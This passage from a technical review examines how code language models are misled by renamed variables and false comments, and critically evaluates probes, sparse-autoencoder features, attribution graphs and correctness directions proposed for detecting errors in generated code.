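A model that gives a wrong answer after renaming may have lost the information it needed, or it may still have it and not use it. Lucchetti and Guha (2024) tried to find out which in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*. In Python and TypeScript, programmers can label a variable with its type, such as `dict` for a lookup table. The researchers removed one label from a real program and had the StarCoderBase models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, fill it in.

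They kept the cases the model got right. Then they made edits that don't change what the program does, such as renaming variables, until the model got the label wrong. In one program, the smaller model correctly predicted `dict` for a variable named `config`. After they renamed the variable to `__tmp0`, it predicted `Repository`, a made-up type.

To repair such errors, they computed a steering direction the same way as the simple probe described earlier, using the original prompts in place of correct programs and the edited prompts in place of incorrect ones. Again in the smaller model, adding this direction to the hidden states on new programs corrected 90% of the Python errors and 75% of the TypeScript errors that came from renaming types. It worked less well when the edits had deleted other type labels.

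Directions computed from Python also corrected errors in TypeScript, and vice versa, so they are unlikely to encode only memorized Python names. In the published version, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) extended the experiment to five models and found that steering worked better than adding solved examples to the prompt.

These results suggest that the models still had the information they needed after the edits but failed to use it. But the 90% figure covers only answers that the edits had made wrong, so it doesn't measure how often the same steering would make a correct answer wrong.

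In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) give more evidence that information about behavior survives renaming. They trained probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 12 billion parameters to recognise what a variable does in a program, such as counting steps, adding up a total or holding the best value so far. On a sample of matched pairs, giving the variable a neutral name lowered the probes' AUC by less than 0.02, to about 0.88.

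But two further results show that such a probe would be hard to use as a check. When the researchers edited a program so that the variable no longer had its role, the probes usually scored the original higher than the edited version. With a fixed cutoff, however, they still assigned the variable its old role in about 70% of the edited programs. Steering the model as it wrote code could also change a variable's role, but often made the code incorrect. When the steered code did pass its tests, steering had no clear overall advantage over adding a random direction.

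Researchers have begun to apply similar methods to security flaws. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) describes a method that switches off attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, to find where a model distinguishes safe code from vulnerable code. The method then uses the result to steer the model as it writes. It locates correctness separately from safety and adds the two directions together. If the two are separate, a check for only one could miss problems with the other.

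### What renaming shows without opening the model

Researchers can detect a model's reliance on misleading names without examining its hidden states. Several groups have done this by changing the names, running the model and comparing the answers.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave functions the names from an unrelated program, then asked models to choose between a description of the function and a description of the unrelated program. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99% of the time with the original names and 99% with neutral placeholders, but only 76% with the borrowed names. Since the placeholders did no harm, the meaning of the borrowed names must have caused the drop. When models instead had to complete a partly written function, the borrowed names reduced the share of correct programs by 17–34%. All the models tested are now old.

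Names matter less when the nearby code determines the answer. In the same work, models had to identify a variable's type from code that determined it, such as a line that assigns it a number. A misleading name changed accuracy by at most about three points, and sometimes raised it.

When accuracy falls after renaming, the model may have lost track of which variable is which rather than trusted the new names. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o could predict the output of 96 contest programs. GPT-4o got 82.9% right with the original names and 82.3% with misleading ones, but only 68.7% when the names were strings of characters that are hard to tell apart.

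The original names also seem to have helped GPT-4o recall some memorised answers instead of working them out. When the researchers changed the inputs to these programs, it gave the answer for the old input 13 times with the original names and twice with misleading ones.

Renaming experiments already show that the name affects the answer, because the researcher changes only the name. Patching identifies a cause inside the model by locating particular hidden states that can shift the answer. A monitor could check those states, and researchers have fewer components to test.

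Patching needs two matched versions of the code and two candidate answers, so someone has to know about the conflict before the experiment starts. It therefore doesn't produce a list of future failures, and an agent working in a repository has only one version of the code. Abdelsalam and colleagues suggest that a tool could one day monitor these internal signals and warn a developer when a model is relying on a misleading cue, but they haven't built one.

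Their experiment meets the first of the four conditions for anticipating an error, because it identifies a heuristic. It partly meets the second, since the heuristic causes wrong predictions and tests, but the models weren't writing the functions themselves. It also suggests that code is risky when its names or comments contradict its behavior. But the researchers built that contradiction into the examples, and a person or program could look for others like it without access to a model's weights. The experiment doesn't test whether an internal check would find anything that such a search would miss.

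### Whether reasoning removes the effect

The four models in the patching experiment are small and answered without working through the code first. Models that reason before answering usually do much better, but misleading names and comments still affect some of them.

Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, added two kinds of false comments to programs and asked models to predict the output. Some comments gave a wrong description of what a line does. Others were hints that pointed to a plausible but wrong result. On 479 questions about programs that people had written, these were the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

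| Model | Accuracy without false comments | Wrong descriptions | Wrong hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 64.5% | −18.8 | −17.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0% | −5.6 | −28.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | −2.7 | −0.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | −4.6 | −1.0 |

The last three are reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B almost always rejected the wrong hints, though QwQ-32B used more than twice as many tokens on average to do so. The hints hurt o3-mini more at higher effort, with a loss of 19.6 points at its low setting and 28.4 at its high one.

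Telling a model to ignore the comments isn't a reliable fix. When Lam and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 that instruction on code with wrong descriptions, its accuracy rose only from 39.7% to 41.8%, compared with 67.8% on clean code. The instruction helped more when the model worked step by step, raising accuracy from 70.2% to 82.1%, but that was still ten points below its step-by-step score on clean code.

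*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) reports the effect in two small reasoning models from 2025. Misleading names reduced DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy from 63.8% to 51.8% and SmolLM3-3B's from 45.0% to 34.2%. Uninformative names made almost no difference to either model, so the misleading meaning probably caused the drop. In an earlier experiment with the same 20 functions, the accuracy of 50 students fell only from 40.5% to 38.0%. The most experienced students did better with misleading names than with the original ones, but there were so few of them that this could easily be chance.

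The most recent model in these experiments is Claude Opus 4.6, so they don't show whether current models still have the problem. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) tested Opus 4.6 on two JavaScript programs. One simulates a force that pushes points apart, which Guzmán Lorenzo renamed from "repulsion" to "attraction". Opus 4.6 corrected misleading names like this one when the code was readable.

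The model behaved differently when Guzmán Lorenzo scrambled the code and asked it to reconstruct the original. It kept the wrong names in all nine runs where the prompt told it to check them. Yet in 15 of 17 runs, it also wrote a comment or explanation that described the force correctly. It had worked out what the code did but didn't use that information when choosing the name.

Changing the task reduced the wrong names far more than asking for a check did. When the prompt asked for a fresh implementation instead of a reconstruction, they appeared in one of five runs for the first program and in none for the second. The wrong names don't change what the program computes, so no test of its output would catch them, but they could mislead the next model that reads the file.

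## Error signals in a small model writing short programs

Most of the experiments with misleading names and comments had models read code. Two other projects looked for signs of error in a model as it wrote code. Both used Gemma 2 2B, a Google model from 2024 with about 2 billion parameters, and MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a benchmark of about 1,000 short tasks such as counting the characters in a string. Google DeepMind has published sparse autoencoders for every layer of this model, so researchers can study its features without training autoencoders themselves. But Gemma 2 2B is far weaker than the models behind current coding agents, and it fails most MBPP problems.

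### Choosing the features

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, gave the model each problem with three test cases and counted its program as correct if it passed all three. They read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, at each of the 26 layers and passed it through that layer's sparse autoencoder.

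These autoencoders work like the one described earlier, except that a feature is active only if it exceeds its own threshold $\theta_i$:

$$z = hW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training minimises the error in the rebuilt state $\hat{h}$ plus a penalty for each active feature:

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active features})$$

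Tahimic and Cheng discarded features that were active on more than 2% of a sample of general text, since those probably have little to do with code. They then used half of the problems to score the remaining features in two ways. To find features that predict errors, they compared how strongly each one was active before wrong and right programs:

$$t = \frac{\text{mean}_{\text{wrong}} - \text{mean}_{\text{right}}}{\sqrt{s^2_{\text{wrong}}/n_{\text{wrong}} + s^2_{\text{right}}/n_{\text{right}}}}$$

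Here $s$ is the spread of the activity and $n$ is the number of programs. Reversing the subtraction gives a score for features that predict correct code. To find features for steering, they compared how *often* each feature was active before right and wrong programs. The separation score is the difference between the two rates, so a feature active before 60% of right programs and 38% of wrong ones scores 0.22.

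The best features had t-values of 5.1 for correct code and 5.7 for errors. The search started from about 400,000 features, which makes these values less striking. Even if none of the features were related to correctness, the highest t-value would typically be between 4 and 5. The best separation scores were 0.221 and 0.201. Tahimic and Cheng describe such features as switch-like, but a feature that worked like a switch would score close to 1.

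### An alarm that flags almost everything

On the 40% of problems set aside for testing, the error feature had a recall of 0.985, a precision of 0.703 and an F1 of 0.821. The feature for correct code had an F1 of only 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents errors as detectable anomalies but has no comparable representation of correctness, and they suggest using the error feature to flag code for review.

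However, the model passed only 29.9% of the problems, so 70.1% of its programs were wrong. If a share $p$ of programs is wrong, a check that flags every program has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p} = \frac{2 \times 0.701}{1.701} \approx 0.824$$

The alarm is therefore no better than flagging everything. The same calculation works for the other results, including those for the version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, which passed 38.4% of the problems:

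| Feature | What it should find | Share of programs | F1 | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error feature, base model | Wrong programs | 70.1% | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Error feature, instruction-tuned model | Wrong programs | 61.6% | 0.772 | 0.762 |
| Correctness feature, base model | Right programs | 29.9% | 0.504 | 0.460 |

The correctness feature, which Tahimic and Cheng consider a failure, beats its baseline by more than the error feature does. Both features have an AUC of about 0.6. The supposed asymmetry between errors and correctness arises mostly because wrong programs were more than twice as common as correct ones.

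Converting the scores into counts makes the problem easier to see. These are approximate figures for 1,000 programs by the base model:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 690 | 11 | 701 |
| Right | 292 | 7 | 299 |
| Total | 982 | 18 | 1,000 |

A developer using this alarm would still have to review 98% of the programs, and most of the 2% it cleared would be wrong.

The feature carries some information, since an AUC of 0.6 on about 400 test problems is unlikely to be due to chance. A stricter cutoff would raise fewer false alarms, but because the signal is so weak, it would also miss many of the errors.

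Tahimic and Cheng also report that the alarm improves at higher temperatures, where the model chooses tokens more randomly. F1 rises from 0.821 at temperature 0 to 0.986 at 1.4. But the alarm reads the hidden state before the model chooses its first token, when temperature has not yet had any effect, so its score for a given problem is the same at every temperature. Only the share of programs that are wrong changes. Flagging every program would give an F1 of 0.986 if about 97% of them failed, which is plausible for a small model choosing tokens that randomly.

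Because the alarm comes before the code, it can't detect a particular mistake, such as a loop that starts at the wrong index. At best, it predicts that the problem will be hard for the model. That could still help an agent decide whether to attempt a task. In this experiment, though, a program counts as right if it passes the three tests in the prompt, so anyone could identify every program that counts as wrong by running those tests. The experiment also doesn't cover errors that the tests miss.

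### Steering and removing the features

A feature that predicts poorly might still affect what the model writes. Tahimic and Cheng tested this by adding the best steering feature for correct code to the model's hidden states. In one case, the task was to count each character in a string, and the model had written a function that gives every character a count of 0. With steering, it wrote a loop that counts them correctly.

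Steering fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 programs, it would fix about 28 and break about 44, lowering the pass rate from 29.9% to about 28.3%. Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when the alarm predicts an error, to keep right programs intact. But the alarm also flags about 292 of the 299 right programs, so it would protect very few of them. Steering through attention heads may work better. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* reports that it reduced vulnerabilities and improved functional correctness.

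The most dramatic result came from removing the same direction from the model altogether. If $d$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, the edit changes the model's weights so that no component can write anything along $d$ into the hidden state:

$$W' = W - Wd^{\top}d$$

Removing the direction broke 83.6% of the programs that had been right, compared with 19.0% when the researchers removed a control feature unrelated to correctness. They conclude that the direction is necessary for generating correct code. But in their example, the edited model wrote comments or nothing at all, rather than a subtly wrong program. The direction also raises the scores of mainly spaces, tabs and comment marks. It may therefore help the model start or format code, which every correct program requires, but have little to do with whether the code is correct.

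The control results show that the model's output is fragile. Removing an irrelevant feature broke almost a fifth of the right programs and fixed 5.5% of the wrong ones. Removing the feature that was supposed to promote wrong code fixed only 2.2% of the wrong programs. So fixing programs with an intervention isn't good evidence that researchers found the cause of the bugs, unless they also show that other interventions fix fewer.

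Tahimic and Cheng also measured the model's attention to each part of the prompt and found that steering toward correct code increased the share on the test cases by 14.6 percentage points. They recommend that prompts prioritize tests over long descriptions. That may be good advice, but the attention result is weak support for it because the same steering broke more programs than it fixed.

### From a line of code to a graph

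CodeCircuit (February 2026) examines the code one line at a time and uses much more of the model's computation. It adapts a method that *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) introduced to check steps of written reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B.

Both methods build an attribution graph, a map of how much each internal feature contributed to later features and to the output. CodeCircuit does this for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B as follows:

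1. Replace part of each layer with a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a hidden state from a few active features, whereas a transcoder uses such features to imitate what one part of the layer (the MLP, which processes each token separately) does to its input.
2. Run the modified model on the text and take the tokens it is most likely to write next, up to ten of them.
3. Work backward from those tokens to find which features raised or lowered their scores, which earlier features drove those, and so on back to the words of the prompt.
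4. Keep only the most influential nodes, using a cutoff of 80% of the total influence.
5. Turn the remaining graph into a fixed list of measurements and give them to a classifier, which predicts whether the line is right or wrong.

For the odd-position loop, such a graph might show that the word "odd" in the prompt activated a feature that raised the score of `1` as the start of the range. A programmer could learn something from that. But the classifier doesn't get this information. Its measurements describe the size and shape of the graph:

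- the probability of the most likely next token, and how evenly the probability is spread over the alternatives
- how many features are active, how strongly, and in which layers
- how much influence passes through "error nodes", which stand for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce
- how many connections there are, how dense they are, and how short the path is from the prompt to the output

None of these measurements identifies a feature, so two graphs could have nearly the same values even if "odd" led to the wrong index in one and "even" led to the right index in the other.

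The shape may not matter much either. Zhao and colleagues removed one group of measurements at a time from their arithmetic classifier. Its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.91 without the shape measurements, and from 0.92 to 0.88 without the measurements of individual features' activity and influence.

### Results in three languages

CodeCircuit translated the MBPP tasks into Java and C++ and trained a separate classifier for each language. It compared these classifiers with about seven simpler scores based on the model's output probabilities or on how its hidden states change from layer to layer.

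| Language | Lines labelled wrong | CodeCircuit AUC | Best simpler score | False alarms when catching 95% of wrong lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 18.4% | 0.80 | 0.51 | 78% |
| C++ | 33.2% | 0.72 | 0.59 | 81% |
| Java | 38.3% | 0.68 | 0.58 | 80% |

The last column is the share of correct lines that the check would flag. In 1,000 lines of Python with this error rate, catching 175 of the 184 wrong lines would also mean flagging about 635 correct ones. About 22% of the flagged lines would be wrong, compared with 18% of all lines. CodeCircuit ranks lines much better than the other scores do, but catching nearly all the errors with it would require flagging most of the code.

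The comparison also favours CodeCircuit because it is the only method in the table that learned from labelled examples. A simple probe trained on the same hidden states would be a fairer comparison. Zhao and colleagues did include trained probes for arithmetic, which reached an AUC of 0.54, against 0.92 for the graphs. That gap may not carry over to code, where probes have done much better, as the next section describes.

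A more serious problem is that the labels depend on a line's position. Once a line violates the task's requirements, it and every line after it are labeled wrong. If the first mistake in a ten-line program is on line 6, lines 1 to 5 are labeled right and lines 6 to 10 wrong, so line number alone separates them perfectly. Across many programs, later lines will be labeled wrong more often than earlier ones.

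Several of CodeCircuit's measurements roughly indicate how much text comes before a line. For example, the number of active features is a total over all the tokens so far. The classifier might be detecting the line's position in the program as well as signs of a mistake. This could also explain why its AUC rises from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92 as programs grow from 10 to 30 lines. CodeCircuit interprets that rise as a sign that the classifier becomes more reliable on complex code. A baseline classifier given only the line number would show how much of the result is due to position, but the paper doesn't include one.

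If the graphs revealed general signs of faulty reasoning, a classifier trained on one language should work on another, especially as the tasks were the same. It mostly doesn't:

| Trained on | Tested on Python | Tested on Java | Tested on C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Java | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| C++ | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

The signs of error seem more likely to be specific to each task than universal. On C++, the classifier trained on Python did worse than the best untrained score. Zhao and colleagues found a similar drop between kinds of reasoning problem and concluded that the signs are task-specific. CodeCircuit instead claims evidence of universal patterns because each transferred classifier beats the probability of the model's most likely token, but that score is easy to beat.

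### Labels from GPT-4o

For CodeCircuit, GPT-4o labeled each line of code 1 or 0 by reading the task and the code, without running it. An AUC of 0.80 therefore measures how well Gemma's internal activity predicts GPT-4o's labels.

That opinion is often wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) found that GPT-4o judged whether programs were correct with 68.5% accuracy when given the problem description. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested GPT-4o and four other models on MBPP and two other benchmarks, using one correct and one incorrect program for each task. The models often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected version. CodeCircuit's prompt asks for neither, so its labeling may reject fewer correct programs. In *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*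 (2026), GPT-4.1-mini, a newer but smaller model, agreed only moderately with test results.

Judging single lines is harder than judging whole programs. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) reports that models can often find some of the faulty lines but rarely all of them. In real Java files with four or more faulty lines, their success rate was close to zero.

Random mistakes in GPT-4o's labels would make CodeCircuit look worse than it is, because no classifier can predict them, but systematic mistakes could make it look better. *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability of Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models locate faults best in the first quarter of a program and worst in the last. If GPT-4o also tends to reject long or unusual code, a classifier could score well by recognising such code, whether or not the code was wrong.

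Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic experiment avoids this problem because a program could check every step. Its AUC of 0.92 is better evidence that attribution graphs can reveal errors. For code, the simplest improvement would be to run each program's tests and see whether CodeCircuit's warnings predict the failures.

Tests don't show which line is at fault, so Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, had incorrect programs repaired automatically and labelled lines according to what the repair changed. Probes on the hidden states of two open-weight models were much worse at predicting wrong lines in a mixture of right and wrong programs than at predicting whether a whole program was wrong. When the program was already known to be wrong, however, the probe's top three lines included a faulty one in 81% of cases in the best setting. A probe like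 this might help a developer find a bug after a test has failed, but a silent error wouldn't cause a test to fail.

### Bugs in existing Java functions

Sparse autoencoder features can also be used to check code that someone else wrote. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) ran buggy Java functions and their corrected versions through GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B. They selected the features whose activity differed most between the two versions and trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on these features to tell buggy code from corrected code.

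Since half of the functions are buggy, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67.

| Source of the bugs | Number of bugs | Best F1 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent bugs from GitHub | 90 | 0.89 | Gemma 2B |
| Defects4J, older bugs from open-source projects | 488 | 0.76 | GPT-2 Small |
| HumanEval, bugs inserted on purpose | 162 | 0.67 | Gemma 2B |

The 0.89 comes from a test set of about 36 functions. Melo and colleagues trained classifiers on every layer of both models, so the best of those scores on so few functions is probably partly luck. On the inserted bugs, the best result only equals the score from flagging everything. The Defects4J result is the most convincing of the three, and it comes from the older and smaller model.

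Melo and colleagues warn that the features may reflect superficial patterns in the text. Other researchers have found that sparse autoencoders can produce features that look just as meaningful when the underlying model is untrained. In one of Melo and colleagues' examples, a function builds a database address and adds a slash even when no database name follows it. A feature in GPT-2 Small is especially active where the code joins the pieces of the address. But the corrected function also joins pieces, so the feature may respond to that kind of code whether or not it contains a bug.

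### Whether a programmer could use the features

Few of the features in these experiments come with a description specific enough for a programmer to act on, such as "this model often confuses the position of an item with its value". Tahimic and Cheng interpreted their features by listing the tokens whose scores each one raises. For the error feature, the list is mostly "None" and "none", with the Japanese word for "none" and some unrelated foreign words. `None` is Python's value for "nothing", so the feature may be related to missing results, but even then a programmer would not know what to look for in the code.

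CodeCircuit's repair experiment comes closest to naming a habit. Gemma had to find where a number belongs in a sorted list, and wrote a binary search, which repeatedly halves the part of the list that remains:

```python
while low <= high:
    mid = (low + high) // 2
    if nums[mid] == target:
        return mid
    elif nums[mid] < target:
        low = mid + 1
    else:
        high = mid        # should be mid - 1
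```

With the list [1, 3, 5, 6], a search for 5 correctly returns position 2, but a search for 2 never ends. Tests that search only for numbers in the list would miss the bug, so this could easily be a silent error.

CodeCircuit flagged the line, and its developers traced the mistake to one feature in the middle layers. They describe the feature as a "greedy matching" heuristic that overrode the exact arithmetic the loop needs. When they set the feature to zero, the model wrote `high = mid - 1`. They also report fixing other errors by strengthening features that were not active enough.

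This shows that the feature influenced the choice in this program, but it is much weaker evidence for the heuristic. Switching off an unrelated feature might also have changed the line, as the control results from Tahimic and Cheng suggest. It is also unclear why greedy matching would produce `high = mid`. A more ordinary explanation is that the model combined two versions of binary search. `high = mid` is correct in the version whose loop begins `while low < high`, but the model may have used it with the other version's condition.

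Zhao and colleagues' main repair is easier to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. They found a strongly active feature associated with multiplication in the final layer. When they set it to zero, the model added first and got the right answer, 147. But a feature that close to the output may do little more than make the model write a multiplication. The experiment doesn't show why the model multiplied too early, or in which other expressions it would make the same mistake.

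The two explanations of the binary search bug lead to different predictions. If Gemma mixes up the two versions, it should also make the opposite mistake and write `high = mid - 1` in a loop that begins `while low < high`. Researchers could test this by changing the condition in the prompt and seeing whether the update changes with it. A programmer could use the result without an attribution graph, by checking that the condition and the update match whenever the model writes a binary search.

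## A correctness score read from hidden states, and whether it holds up

CodeCircuit has to build an attribution graph for every line it checks. Using a correctness direction takes much less computation, because it needs only the hidden states that a model already computes when it reads or writes a program. In early experiments, scoring candidate programs with such a direction was a better way to find the correct ones than using the model's own confidence. Later experiments have made it much less clear what the direction measures.

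### From two averages to a score

The simplest recipe is the difference of averages described earlier, which gives a direction $v$ from incorrect programs toward correct ones. A new program $x$ with hidden state $h(x)$ then gets this score:

$$s(x) = \frac{h(x) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. Two correct programs have the states (3, 5) and (5, 5), which average (4, 5). Two incorrect ones have (0, 1) and (2, 1), which average (1, 1). The direction is (3, 4), and its length is 5. Now score two new programs:

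- Program A, at (2, 3), scores (2 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 5 = 3.6.
- Program B, at (4, 1), scores (4 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 3.2.

A therefore ranks above B. The scores have no natural cutoff between right and wrong, so researchers mostly use them to compare programs for the same task.

The subtraction keeps every difference between the two groups, including those unrelated to correctness. Suppose the first number reflects whether the code is right and the second reflects only who wrote it. If people wrote the correct examples and a language model wrote the incorrect ones, the direction mixes the two properties and scores A above B, even though B does better on the first number.

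### Picking the right program out of four

Ribeiro and Devanbu tested a variant of this recipe on Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, CodeLlama 7B and OpenCoder 8B. They paired a correct and an incorrect program for each task, then used principal component analysis (PCA) instead of subtracting averages. PCA found the direction along which the differences within pairs varied most. They then gave each model four programs for a new task, one correct and three incorrect, and picked the program with the highest score.

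These are the results on BigCodeBench, a benchmark whose tasks call external Python libraries. Likelihood is the probability the model assigns to the code. Stated confidence is the model's answer when asked how sure it is, using the better of two ways of asking.

| Model | Likelihood | Stated confidence | Direction from BigCodeBench | Direction from MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 5.7% | 28.9% | 51.1% | 47.8% |
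| Qwen | 5.0% | 41.1% | 54.4% | 40.2% |
| CodeLlama | 4.8% | 24.7% | 50.3% | 25.8% |
| OpenCoder | 6.4% | 27.3% | 56.3% | 29.5% |

The direction derived from other BigCodeBench tasks beats both kinds of confidence. With MBPP+, a cleaned-up subset of MBPP, the advantage shrinks or disappears.

The 5% score in the likelihood column is well below the 25% or so expected from guessing, which means the models consistently assigned the correct program a lower likelihood than the wrong ones. This is probably because the correct program was always the benchmark's own reference solution, while Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the wrong ones. A direction that detected only the style of reference solutions would also do well on this test.

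A second experiment removes that clue. Each model wrote ten programs per task and ranked them using a direction from the same benchmark. The table shows how often the top-ranked program was correct. HumanEval is a set of 164 short, self-contained problems.

| Model | HumanEval, random pick | HumanEval, direction | BigCodeBench, random pick | BigCodeBench, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 38.0% | 41.3% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
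| Qwen | 64.5% | 85.1% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| CodeLlama | 35.5% | 35.5% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| OpenCoder | 76.9% | 63.6% | 7.6% | 6.8% |

Only Qwen on HumanEval shows a large gain, and its 85.1% matches its score from a single low-temperature attempt. On BigCodeBench, the direction did slightly worse than a random pick for all four models. Correct programs were so rare there that the gaps may be due to chance, but the advantage from the first experiment does not appear. Directions from other data sometimes did better, though the best source varied by model and few of the differences were statistically significant.

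Ribeiro and Devanbu emphasise that their ranking improves on a single attempt by 51.1% on average on BigCodeBench. That figure also counts correct programs ranked below first place, and a random order achieves 32.5%.

### A prediction before any code exists

Like Tahimic and Cheng's alarm, a probe can work from the end of the prompt alone. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) applies such a probe to Qwen3-4B on 444 programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The model solved 40.1% of them on its first attempt. A linear classifier trained on the hidden states predicted which ones with an AUC of 0.881.

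Longer problems tend to be harder, so Di Cicco checked whether the probe was just measuring length. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657. The probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco subtracted the linear effect of length from every number in the hidden state.

So the probe's score reflects more than length, but it may still reflect problem difficulty. The problems range from easy to hard, and Di Cicco didn't test the probe within a single difficulty level. With only one attempt per problem, we also can't tell whether a failure was due to a hard problem or an unlucky attempt.

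*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how well a problem's wording alone predicts success. It compares two ways of predicting whether any of five attempts at a LiveCodeBench problem would pass: a probe, and a classifier that uses only which words are in the prompt. For Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, the probe reached an AUC of 0.91 and the word classifier 0.86. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the word classifier did slightly better, at 0.83 against the probe's 0.81.

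A score can have a high AUC even if it reflects only the difficulty of the problem. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at an easy problem and gets nine right, then makes ten at a hard problem and gets one right. A score based only on difficulty gives every easy attempt a 1 and every hard attempt a 0. Of the 100 pairs of a right and a wrong attempt, it orders 81 correctly and 1 incorrectly, and 18 are ties. Counting ties as half, its AUC is 0.90. Within either problem, its AUC is only 0.5, because right and wrong attempts get the same score.

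In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) measured both kinds of AUC. They collected up to ten attempts per problem from Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, in Python, C++ and Java, and trained probes on hidden states from before and after the model wrote its code.

| Model and position | All attempts together | Attempts at the same problem | Same problem, new language |
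|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, before the code | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.531 |
| Qwen3-Coder, after the code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.627 |
| gpt-oss, before the code | 0.720 | 0.524 | 0.478 |
| gpt-oss, after the code | 0.864 | 0.781 | 0.623 |

Before the model writes any code, a probe cannot predict which attempts at a problem will fail, because every attempt starts from the same prompt and so has the same hidden state. The small departures from 0.5 in these results are presumably noise. The probe can still estimate how likely the model is to fail on a given problem, and for Qwen3-Coder that estimate accounts for nearly all of the high pooled score.

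An estimate of how difficult a task is for a particular model can still be useful. On maths problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that such estimates predicted gpt-oss-20b's failures better than difficulty ratings based on human results. They also used probes to send each problem to a suitable model, and matched the strongest model's accuracy at about 70% lower cost. If a model fails a task every time, predicting the task's difficulty is enough to predict the failure.

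### 576 ways to build the direction

In the August 2026 follow-up, Ribeiro and colleagues asked how much the original result depended on the way they had built the direction. They used the same four models and the same test with four candidates, and varied everything else:

- **Method:** the difference of averages or PCA.
- **Position:** the hidden state at the last token, or the average over the response.
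- **Prompt for building the direction:** the task and code alone, a question about correctness, or an instruction to write correct or incorrect code.
- **Prompt for testing it:** the task and code alone, or the question about correctness.
- **Source of the examples:** the same benchmark, MBPP+, or a small set of synthetic tasks.

With two benchmarks and four models, this makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 576 configurations.

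The best recipe on BigCodeBench was the difference of averages, taken over the whole response, with only the task and code in the prompt. Using examples from BigCodeBench, it chose the right program 71–77% of the time, well above the 50–56% in the original experiment. But its accuracy for Mistral fell from 73.5% to 36.3% with examples from MBPP+, and to 24.6%, no better than guessing, with the synthetic ones.

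The averages over all configurations show the same pattern, though it is much weaker on HumanEval:

| Source of the examples | Tested on BigCodeBench | Tested on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| The same benchmark | 52% | 50% |
| MBPP+ | 35% | 43% |
| Synthetic tasks | 22% | 42% |

When the researchers grouped all their choices into examples, method and model, the source of the examples accounted for 75% of the variation in accuracy on BigCodeBench but only 18% on HumanEval.

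Using the difference of averages instead of PCA was the only choice that was reliably better on both benchmarks. The best position to read from differed between them. With the recipe above, averaging over the response scored 71–77% on BigCodeBench, compared with 48–54% for the last token, but on HumanEval the last token scored 65–75% and averaging scored 50–64%. Somebody using the method on a new project would therefore need labelled examples from that project to choose the settings.

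The 71–77% result has the same problem as the original test, since the right answer is still the reference solution and other models wrote the wrong ones. In the synthetic examples, one model wrote both the right and the wrong solutions, so authorship gives no clue to which is right. Directions from these examples do no better than guessing on BigCodeBench, as one would expect if the high scores there came mostly from recognising reference solutions. But they average 42% on HumanEval, so authorship can't be the whole explanation. The synthetic set also has only 20 tasks, which may be too few to find a good direction.

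### Bugs planted on purpose

If incidental differences such as style are the problem, an obvious remedy is to build the direction from programs that differ only in the bug. Ribeiro and colleagues made such pairs in four steps:

1. Take a correct solution and make one small edit, using one of 20 kinds of mutation. Examples are replacing `+` with `-`, changing a constant, deleting a statement and returning `None` instead of a value. Starting a loop at 1 instead of 0 would be a mutation of this sort.
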